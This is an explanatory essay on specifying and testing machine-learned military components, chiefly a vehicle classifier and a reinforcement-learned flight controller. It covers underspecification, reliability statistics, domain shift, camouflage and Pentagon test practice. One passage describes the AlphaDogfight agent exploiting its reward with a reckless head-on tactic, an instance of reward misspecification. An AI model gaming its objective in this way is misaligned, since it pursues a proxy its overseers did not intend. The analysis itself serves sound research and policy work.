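The law also protects some vehicles that look like targets. An army may build its ambulances on the same hull as its troop carriers, so that only a red cross, which may be covered in mud, tells them apart. It therefore seems wise to define the classifier's function as flagging vehicles that look armoured rather than identifying military objectives, which no image classifier could do.

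### Fifty classifiers with the same score

Even clear labels don't solve the problem, because many different networks can fit them equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave differently on data from other sources.

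The group illustrates how this happens with a simple epidemic model. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 36% at the peak of the second. If a program must return one pair of values, which of the matching pairs it returns will depend on something unrelated to the disease, such as where its search began.

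A neural network has millions of adjustable values, so it leaves far more room for such accidents. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same set of more than a million photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. On the standard test they averaged about 76% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer one copy. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in odd positions, the average was also low, about 26%, but the copies differed little. How far the copies diverge therefore depends on the kind of change, and the standard score did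 not reveal that they would diverge.

The group found the same pattern in medical models. Copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease agreed closely on photographs from familiar cameras, but less closely on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. Copies of a model for skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall.

A maker who trains the vehicle classifier ten times may therefore have ten classifiers that pass the acceptance test, and will deliver one of them. The specification gives no reason to choose that one over the other nine. Retraining after approval can likewise produce a different classifier that passes the same test, which is a good reason not to use the score on that test alone to judge whether a retrained weapon "substantially differs" from the approved one.

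Later work applies the same point to comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) builds on an earlier estimate that, in 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, a claim to have outperformed a rival model had more than a 5% chance of being false. That estimate left out variation between random seeds. When the paper included this variation in preliminary simulations, such claims needed more evidence. A defence ministry that compares one trained copy of each of two classifiers could likewise mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between models.

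*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, builds clinicians' experience into the model to compensate for what the data leave out. This helps only where experts can put their experience into a usable form.

### A reward in place of examples

Developers who train a flight controller often have no labelled examples to give it. They can use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts the agent's weights to raise the expected value of

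r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This looks more like a specification than a pile of photographs does, because somebody has written down the goal as a formula. But anything the designers wanted and left out of the formula has no effect on training.

In the final of the August 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent made by the company Heron Systems flew a simulated F-16 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won 5–0. Only nose guns were allowed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final at Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory in Maryland, as part of a programme meant to build trust in autonomy. *AI Versus Ace* credits the agent with four billion training dogfights, equal to about 12 years of experience. At that rate each fight would have lasted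 a tenth of a second, so the four billion were probably simulation steps.

The agent tended to attack head-on, firing its guns. According to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, it would practically play chicken with its opponent, and human pilots pointed out that this would break the rules for training flights. The tactic worked very well by the standards of the contest. The agent had 213 kills and 16 losses against other companies' programs, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

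An example with invented numbers shows how a reward can favour such a tactic. Suppose a head-on attack destroys the opponent 80% of the time and the attacker 20% of the time, while a more patient attack destroys the opponent 60% of the time and the attacker 5% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a kill and −1 for a loss, the head-on attack averages 0.6 and the patient one 0.55, so training favours the head-on attack. If the air force minds losing its own aircraft three times as much as it values a kill, a loss should count as −3. The averages then become 0.2 and 0.45, which makes the patient attack the better choice.

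It isn't obvious that the agent did anything wrong. Training rules exist to keep pilots alive during practice, and Sandboxx notes that real dogfights have no such limits. An air force might welcome the tactic in a cheap uncrewed aircraft that it is ready to lose. But DIGIT reported that DARPA was also looking for ways for human and machine pilots to share control of a fighter, and with a person on board the same manoeuvre risks that person's life. Until someone decides which aircraft the agent is for and how much losing it would matter, nobody can say whether the head-on attack is a fault. More generally, Adelard notes that AI systems often reach their goals in ways their developers did not expect, and that observers then struggle to tell an unusual success from a failure.

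The designers could add a penalty for flying too close to another aircraft. A penalty of the right size would correct the behaviour they had seen, but they would have to anticipate each further omission or wait for the agent to exploit it.

### Writing down part of the rule

Salay and Czarnecki's first remedy is to avoid machine learning wherever an ordinary program would do. Engineers can't fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar or laser sensors. A car that only has to avoid hitting things may need only that. This helps less with the vehicle classifier, because a program that reported every large object on the road would leave the operator to classify them all.

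Where learning is unavoidable, Salay and Czarnecki propose writing the strongest *partial* specification that engineers can write, a formal constraint that all of the component's inputs and outputs must satisfy but that doesn't determine every answer. In the table, F(I) is the component's answer to picture I. The pedestrian examples are theirs, and the last column adapts them to the classifier.

| Constraint | Meaning | For pedestrians | For armoured vehicles |
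|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | If I meets the condition, F(I) must be "yes" | Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing | A tracked hull carrying a turret with a long gun |
| Necessary condition | F(I) may be "yes" only if I meets the condition | Less than 8 feet tall | More than two metres long |
| Invariant g | F(g(I)) = F(I) | Shifting the picture one pixel to the right | Adding light snow |
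| Probabilistic constraint | Many answers together must fit a known distribution | The usual spread of heights | The usual share of armour in the traffic |
| Context | The answer must suit the surroundings | Near the road and not in a shop window | Not on the roof of a house |

Developers can check their labels against such constraints, build the constraints into the loss during training, and test the finished network against them. For example, the snow invariant lets a tester add snow to a labelled picture and reuse the old label.

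The sufficient condition has a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. To check whether a picture contains a turret, a program needs a definition of "turret" in pixels, which is as hard to write as one of "tank". They suggest describing shapes with a jointed model of parts that a program can fit to the image, but developers also have to train such models partly from examples. The necessary condition is better grounded, since software can calculate an object's length from the aircraft's height, the camera's angle and the lens. But it excludes very little, because almost every car, bus and tractor is more than two metres long. Checking the constraints that would separate a tank from a tractor tends to require another learned component.

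Invariants also need to be specified carefully. A classifier of armoured vehicles should give the same answer however a vehicle is painted, but if its users also rely on it to avoid attacking ambulances, it must not ignore a red cross.

### What people can still recognise

An invariant for snow also needs a limit, since in a heavy enough blizzard nobody could see the tank. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their principle is that if a change in a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the component's either.

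They started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision, kept the 954 that apply to single images, and chose eight kinds of change that correspond to such hazards, including blur, frost, brightness and electronic noise. They needed a common scale for these changes, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. Their measure of visual change is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and otherwise 1 minus an established score for how much visual information survives.

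About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. For each kind of change, the researchers collected five answers on each of 1,000 degraded pictures and on the originals, 80,000 answers in all. They set the limit for each change at the point where human accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for shifts in colour. Within each limit, a component's accuracy on degraded pictures must be no lower than on the originals. A companion requirement, with its own limits, is only that the component's answers stay the same. Checking this needs no labels, which would be an advantage on a battlefield where many vehicles are unidentified.

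ResNet-50 failed both requirements for noise. On the accuracy requirement, its average loss was only 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. The researchers required 95% confidence that the true loss was zero or less, but the data could not exclude a loss of about 1.5 points. This rule is very strict, because a component with a true loss of exactly zero would fail it about 19 times in 20, however large the sample. A practical standard would have to permit some small stated loss.

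The rule is also lenient because it compares a component only with itself. In one worked example, a classifier that correctly identifies about a third of both the original pictures and the brightened copies satisfies the accuracy requirement. An army would need a separate requirement for basic accuracy. It would also have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras and trained analysts, because the limits depend on the pictures. For frost, the limit was only 0.61 on a set of much smaller photographs.

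Camouflage is harder to cover with this principle. The eight changes imitate weather, optics and electronics, which don't adapt to the component, whereas an enemy chooses paint and netting to deceive. If the camouflage fools people as well, the principle sets no requirement for the classifier.

### Requirements on the pictures

If the training data act as the specification, engineers can still set requirements for what the data contain. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues suggest treating training data as detailed requirements (*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, 2022). They would derive a data set specification from the system's stated operating conditions by listing every attribute that matters and sampling across all of them. Dietterich similarly organises data collection by scenario (*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical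 Systems?*, 2025). Salay and Czarnecki want the data to include riskier cases more often than they naturally occur, so that errors become rarer where they would do the most harm.

The lists grow quickly. Five kinds of weather, four of light, four seasons, six kinds of terrain, twenty types of vehicle and eight viewing directions make 76,800 combinations. Fifty pictures of each would total 3.84 million. Some of these combinations never occur, but a list can cover only the attributes that somebody thought of, and this one omits mud, netting, battle damage and the age of the camera.

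In the University of York post that described the thrust reverser, Ashmore recommends starting from the intent behind a requirement. Engineers would use that intent to find the cases that matter, then ask how the training data represent each one and how the tests address it. He warns that data on some failures may be difficult or even unethical to obtain. The vehicle classifier has a similar problem, because pictures of an enemy's newest carrier under wartime netting may not exist before a war starts.

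Practitioners struggle to specify even a short list of conditions. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Six complained that they had no requirements for the variety of data or no way to tell when a data set was complete. One wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had agreed with colleagues to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. A requirement that pictures contain a road didn't specify what kind of road.

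Some teams chose data using practices they had not properly documented. Five interviewees found no suitable guidance in their safety standards, and one noted that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only prescribes a process for software. Another could not examine how a network worked because the supplier kept this secret. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and none of the companies was a defence firm. Military secrecy would probably make suppliers' networks even harder to examine.

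### Nobody specified the human observer either

Armies have always relied on human observers who could not define "armoured vehicle" precisely enough for a software engineer. Demanding such a definition from a network can look like a double standard. Human observers also make mistakes. In April 1994, two US fighter pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

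Trust doesn't always require a complete specification, as the objection says, but armies have other grounds for trusting people, and most of these don't carry over to a network. A recruit may pass a vehicle-recognition course after identifying a few hundred pictures, far fewer than a classifier's test set contains. The examiner can infer a lot from this small test because the recruit's eyesight works much like everyone else's, and selection has screened out people whose eyesight doesn't. Someone who can recognize a tank in sunshine can generally recognize it in drizzle. But D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, which shared a design, a training set and a test score, performed differently from one another on pixelated pictures.

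Recruits also arrive with some idea of what tanks are for. A sergeant told to report anything that could hurt the convoy can apply that order to a vehicle that no instructor mentioned, such as an armoured bulldozer, and can ask whether it counts. An image classifier only returns a score for the bulldozer. A language model could generate that question, but its intended function is even harder to specify.

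Accountability helps prevent errors as well as explain them. Observers know that their army can retrain, discipline or prosecute them for carelessness, so most take more care. After an accident, investigators can ask them what they saw and what they believed. The prospect of being punished or questioned has no effect on a learned component, so responsibility has to rest with the people around it. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", to take the blame for errors that the person may have had no good way to notice or explain. An operator who has a few seconds to accept or reject a box on a screen could easily end up in that position.

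In one respect the classifier is easier to examine than the sergeant, because engineers can test it on a million pictures overnight and, after an accident, rerun the same frozen weights on the same footage. The classifier also needs closer examination. A sergeant who mistakes a certain bus for a troop carrier is one observer among many, but a classifier installed on 500 aircraft will make that mistake on all of them.

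## How much can testing establish?

How much a million test pictures can show about a classifier depends on how rare its failures must be and how closely the pictures match what it will see in service. Engineers can calculate whether a million pictures are enough to support a required failure rate, but in a war the enemy can partly control what the classifier sees.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

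Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of trials, and no trial affects another. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a component with a rate of exactly p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, n is about 3,000. When p is small, n is close to 3 divided by p. If the component fails once during the test, the same claim needs about 4,700 trials in all, or about 6,300 if it fails twice.

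*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating controllers trained by reinforcement learning, applies the same reasoning to a simulated robot. About 45 runs without a failure give 90% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 5% of runs. The test needs so few runs because it only has to rule out failure rates of 5% or more. An air force that accepted a flight controller on that evidence might lose one aircraft in every twenty flights.

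The 95% means that a component at the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a component which has passed is actually good also depends on how many bad ones developers submit. The test can also easily reject a good component. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets the number of trials by power analysis, which limits the risk of rejecting a good component as well as the risk of accepting a bad one.

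Testing the vehicle classifier at this size would be a big job but an ordinary one. The testers would need about 3,000 different civilian vehicles, filmed on different days, and people to label them. Three thousand frames of one bus, filmed by a circling aircraft, would not be enough, because a classifier that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right too. If the classifier flagged none of the 3,000 vehicles, the army could claim fewer than one false alarm per thousand civilian vehicles on roads like those in the test. Even at a rate of one per thousand, about half of the flags would be wrong on a road where one vehicle in a thousand is armoured.

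### A billion hours

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this limit would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 500 aircraft flying day and night would need almost 700 years.

Butler and Finelli made this case for NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with ten thousand units.

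Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could get round the problem by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the programs' trends to the required level and estimated that finding just the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

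Faster testing helps more, but only for components that rarely act. If a component receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Developers can test copies of a classifier on a thousand computers at once, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is right. For pictures of vehicles, a person usually has to do that.

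A designer could instead run several separately written programs and let them vote. If the programs failed independently, the probability of them all failing together would be the product of their individual failure probabilities, and so much smaller than any one of them. Butler and Finelli found that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The assumption looks even weaker for two networks trained on the same pictures, since the same cases would be missing from both networks' training.

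Littlewood and Strigini independently reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought it still held, though requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on, while a proposed new reactor needed one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They rejected the common reading of their work as setting a universal limit of about one in 10,000 or 100,000.

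In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Scheduled air transport has been remarkably safe, although nobody tested airliners' software for a billion hours first. Strigini (2025) acknowledges this safety record in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, but recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned its requirement of one in a billion "into a claimed fact". The record came later, from years of flying. Until then, confidence rested heavily on the chain from requirement to code. A neural network lacks that chain, so confidence in it has to depend more on tests.

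How much the limits of testing matter depends on what the component does. A classifier that only draws boxes around objects might be acceptable with a failure rate that a few thousand trials can demonstrate. For a learned flight controller whose failure would kill a crew, testing alone can't come close to demonstrating the reliability that civil aviation standards require.

### What earlier evidence is worth

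Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them combine that knowledge with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies these methods to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. By the formula above, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

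Suppose, though, that before any road test the engineers have good grounds for 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the least favourable assumption about the other 10%, which is that the car is only just worse than a human, because that fault is the hardest for a test to expose. The odds that the car is good are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.

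Each mile without a death raises the odds very slightly, because such miles are slightly more likely in a good car. If p is the human rate and ε the engineers' target, n such miles multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)). Setting this equal to 19/9 gives

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

which is a quarter of the original figure. But if the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and the test must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than if they had ignored their prior knowledge. For a classifier with a limit of one failure in a thousand, and a target a hundred times better, the same reasoning gives about 750 trials with strong prior confidence and about 5,200 with weak.

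The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems around the learned part, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. A new military classifier has little record of that kind, so 10% may be a more realistic starting point. With only this prior knowledge, no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim better than the target.

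The arithmetic also assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption and found that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, testing is futile because good results will eventually lower that confidence. This can happen because a very long run of successes may be a sign that conditions stayed easy. For example, if a classifier makes no mistakes during a cloudless month, that is little evidence of how well it works in rain.

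Failures affect confidence more than successes do, and the type of failure matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares logs that separate false alarms from misses with logs that record only "failure". If the assessor's earlier evidence leaves open the possibility that a classifier never makes one of these errors, a single error of that kind can make it impossible to regain 95% confidence, however many successes follow. An assessor whose log records only "failure" might conclude that a modest amount of extra testing would be enough. Test ranges should therefore log misses and false alarms separately.

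Retraining makes this harder. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new testing such a change requires. If the engineers are certain that a new version of the car is no worse than the old one, the 69 million miles carry over in full. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply if an unchanged car moves to another city.

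### A change of sensor and angle

Military components may face much greater changes than a move to another city. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experiment with a target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, as relayed by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

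The program estimated that it was right 90% of the time, but this was not a measured or expected success rate. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed it on the wrong training data. In service, an operator would see the program's confidence but not its accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the published account can't show which change caused the poor performance. It also doesn't give the number of trials.

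Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, varied such conditions one at a time, using pictures from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground at night and through cloud. A modern network scored 99.1% on MSTAR, a standard set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every picture, in both training and testing, the network still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, because it could often identify the vehicle from the ground around it.

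That clue disappears when the scenery changes. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, Shaya trained a network on pictures from two simple scenes. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other pictures from those scenes, but only 22.8% in three new scenes. Another copy, trained and tested on the vehicles alone, identified 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had caused some of the first copy's errors. A rival network, trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images, did no better. It matched the first network's 99.1% on MSTAR, but scored 6 points higher than the first network when the vehicles were blanked out, so it relied more on the background. This is another case of underspecification, in a setting much closer to the battlefield.

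Viewing angle mattered just as much. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

The most troubling result for an army is that having pictures of only some vehicle types from the test angle made the network worse at identifying the rest. Shaya gave the network pictures of thirty types from the test angle, but showed it the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified just 9.0% of those ten correctly, compared with 22.4% when it had no pictures of any type from the test angle. It misidentified nearly nine in ten of them as one of the other thirty types. In an army's library, the missing pictures are likely to be of the enemy's newest vehicles. If military vehicles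 behave like these civilian ones, a classifier could appear accurate overall while misidentifying the vehicles that matter most.

### Camouflage

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of camouflage, a change that an enemy makes on purpose. The group, mostly from the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Most of these were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. Mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines naming a vehicle correctly with locating it accurately, fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

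The researchers then used image-editing models to add camouflage to the training pictures. As a crude comparison, they also covered parts of the vehicles with black bars.

| Training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With artificial camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
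| With artificial camouflage from an editor tuned on real examples, in half the pictures | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Artificial camouflage recovered a good part of the loss for foliage and netting, but did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised material that the editing model could not imitate convincingly. Tuning the editor on 14 examples and using more of its pictures fixed that but made the detector somewhat worse on foliage. Developers can therefore prepare for disguises they know about, though perhaps not equally well for all of them at once. The test sets were small and the group tried only one detector, so the exact figures may not apply to other detectors or to aerial views.

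Some changes in the images make a detector fail almost completely. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports how well one detector of small infrared targets performed on four image collections, measured by the overlap between the pixels it marked and the target's true pixels, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.608 on one collection and 0.001 on another, which showed tiny ships from space. Other changes go untested because nobody has the images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that every sequence in an existing counter-drone benchmark, including those recorded at night, was recorded in clear air. A high score on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a detector works in fog.

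### When the enemy picks the mix

An overall score is an average over whatever mix of conditions the testers used. Suppose the vehicle classifier finds 95% of armoured vehicles in the open and 55% of those under netting. If one vehicle in twenty has netting, it finds 93% overall, and a test with enough pictures will confirm that figure precisely. After a few losses, the enemy puts netting on every vehicle, and the figure drops to 55% even though the classifier hasn't changed. The test result was accurate, but only for the earlier mix.

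Weather can also change the mix of inputs, but an enemy has a strong reason to look for the inputs the component handles worst, and will keep using any disguise that works. Once the mix has changed, more trials from the old mix only give a more precise estimate of an error rate that is no longer relevant.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, proposes that testers estimate how fast an opponent can find new ways to exploit a system and how fast its owners can counter them, rather than test the system against a fixed list of tricks. If the enemy needs two weeks to devise a new disguise and the army needs three months to retrain and retest its classifier, the classifier will be out of date for most of the war. In peacetime, however, both estimates come from exercises against an opposing team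 that may be more or less inventive than the real enemy.

### Choosing what to test

*Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, recommends judging test data by how well they cover the operating conditions and keeping them separate from the training data. Full coverage is rarely possible. Even the modest list of conditions in the previous section produces 76,800 combinations, and showing a failure rate below one in a thousand for each would take about 230 million trials.

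Testers need far fewer pictures if they cover every *pair* of conditions instead of every combination, such as each vehicle type from each direction and each kind of weather on each terrain. Since one picture covers many pairs at once, about 160 well-chosen pictures might be enough for that list. This works well if most failures come from one condition or a combination of two. It would miss a failure that needs snow, dusk and a particular carrier seen from behind, and one picture per pair gives almost no information about how often a failure occurs.

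To estimate a rate, testers need random samples from the expected conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* builds a statistical model of those conditions and draws test cases from it, and notes that existing test cases often don't follow such a distribution. Testers can combine the two approaches by measuring the classifier separately in each important condition and weighting the results by how common each condition is likely to be. When the enemy starts using netting, the staff can change the weights and get a new estimate the same day if testers have already measured the classifier's performance with netting.

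In adversarial testing, people or programs deliberately try to make the component fail. They may try decoys, disguises or small changes to the input, and use each failure to guide the next attempt. They can find in days a weakness that random sampling would almost never hit, which makes adversarial testing the most direct rehearsal for an adaptive enemy. But the results are hard to turn into a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a counterexample proves that failure is possible but not that it is too frequent, and that failing to find one doesn't bound the rate. A clean result may only mean that the attackers lacked skill or time. Testers should at least record how much effort each weakness took to find.

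### Simulated trials

Simulation makes it practical to run very large numbers of trials. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. With that many trials, sample size is no longer the main concern. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct.

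If the simulator were perfect, ten million simulated trials without a failure would support a failure rate below about three in ten million. But if it leaves out one in a hundred of the situations that occur in reality, and the component fails in all of them, the true failure rate is one in a hundred. Another billion simulated trials wouldn't reveal it.

The simulator needs validation too. The natural method is to repeat some of the simulated scenes in the real world and compare both how many vehicles the classifier misclassifies and which ones. Images that look right to people may not be good enough. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that a well-known set of overhead aircraft images, some of them synthetic, introduces a gap between simulation and reality. States at the UN argued over whether simulations should be "realistic",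 but these comparisons would be needed whatever wording they chose.

*The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of QinetiQ, describes how a test programme could move gradually from simulation to live trials. QinetiQ runs test ranges for the British military, so it has a commercial interest in testing. At first everything is simulated. Next, the software receives recorded or live data from real aircraft while it is still on the ground. The uncrewed aircraft then flies, but the crewed aircraft it works with are still simulated. Later both fly in separate airspace, and engineers use the data to check their model of the uncrewed aircraft. They gradually reduce the separation only after that check. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs still doubt that testing alone will give satisfactory assurance, especially for systems that go on learning in service.

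Some weapons are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues would expand the role of such systems gradually, as is done with junior doctors. The military would first approve the least risky task, under supervision. While doing that task during exercises or operations, the system would also record what it would have done with more freedom, and evaluators would use the record to decide whether to extend its role. An armed drone might begin by only reporting vehicles, while recording which ones it would have attacked. Evaluators could then assess those decisions under real conditions without anyone carrying them out, but they couldn't learn how an enemy would have reacted.

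### Pentagon practice

US military testing traditionally has two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, and operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can carry out missions with it in realistic conditions. This sequence suits an aircraft whose design is settled before it enters service. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that the sequence fails for AI because AI components need repeated retraining as conditions change. The committee was certain that models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data.

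It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test, buy and maintain AI. The few examples it knew of, such as the Pentagon's image-analysis programme Project Maven, had added AI to existing systems outside the normal purchasing process. Discussing this kind of testing, one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." Three years earlier, Porter and colleagues had reported that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked weapons programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI, none responded, though the centre's own count was several hundred. Budgets, politics and disagreement over what counts as AI may have contributed.

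The committee's remedy was to monitor models in service, record the conditions in which they fail, retrain them and test them again. This is sensible against an enemy who keeps changing, but testers must gather at least some of the statistical evidence for a model's reliability again after each retraining. With weekly updates, the army would have time to test each version on a few thousand labelled pictures, which could support a claim of one failure in a thousand but not a much stronger one. Retraining also needs data from the front, and the committee warned that many forward units will lack the communications to send it.

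The National Academies say that users decide how much testing is enough as much as developers and testers do, and that users will compare a system with what they had before. Testers could apply this to the vehicle classifier by having one group of operators search footage with it and another search without it, then comparing the armoured vehicles each group found and the civilian vehicles each group mistakenly reported. This comparison needs no absolute pass mark, but testers could approve a poor tool just because the old method was worse.

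The Pentagon has since issued its own guidance. A December 2024 manual covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and an early 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports on them to Congress, and the law still requires its report before a major weapon can go into full production. Its smaller staff will have more to assess when learned components change every few months.

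## Can limits on use bound what the system does?

The test results for the vehicle classifier hold only for the mix of roads, weather and vehicles in the test pictures. An army can keep collecting pictures to cover more of the world, or it can fly the classifier only where conditions resemble those already tested. In the second case, "appropriate use" can mean use within a written list of operating conditions, and a mission planner can ask whether each condition holds.

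### Writing the conditions down

Car makers call such a list an operational design domain. The definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the domain as a subset of everything a vehicle might meet, written as statements about attributes such as terrain, weather and traffic. "Rain below 5 millimetres an hour" would work as such a statement, but "good weather" would be too vague because two people could disagree about whether it held.

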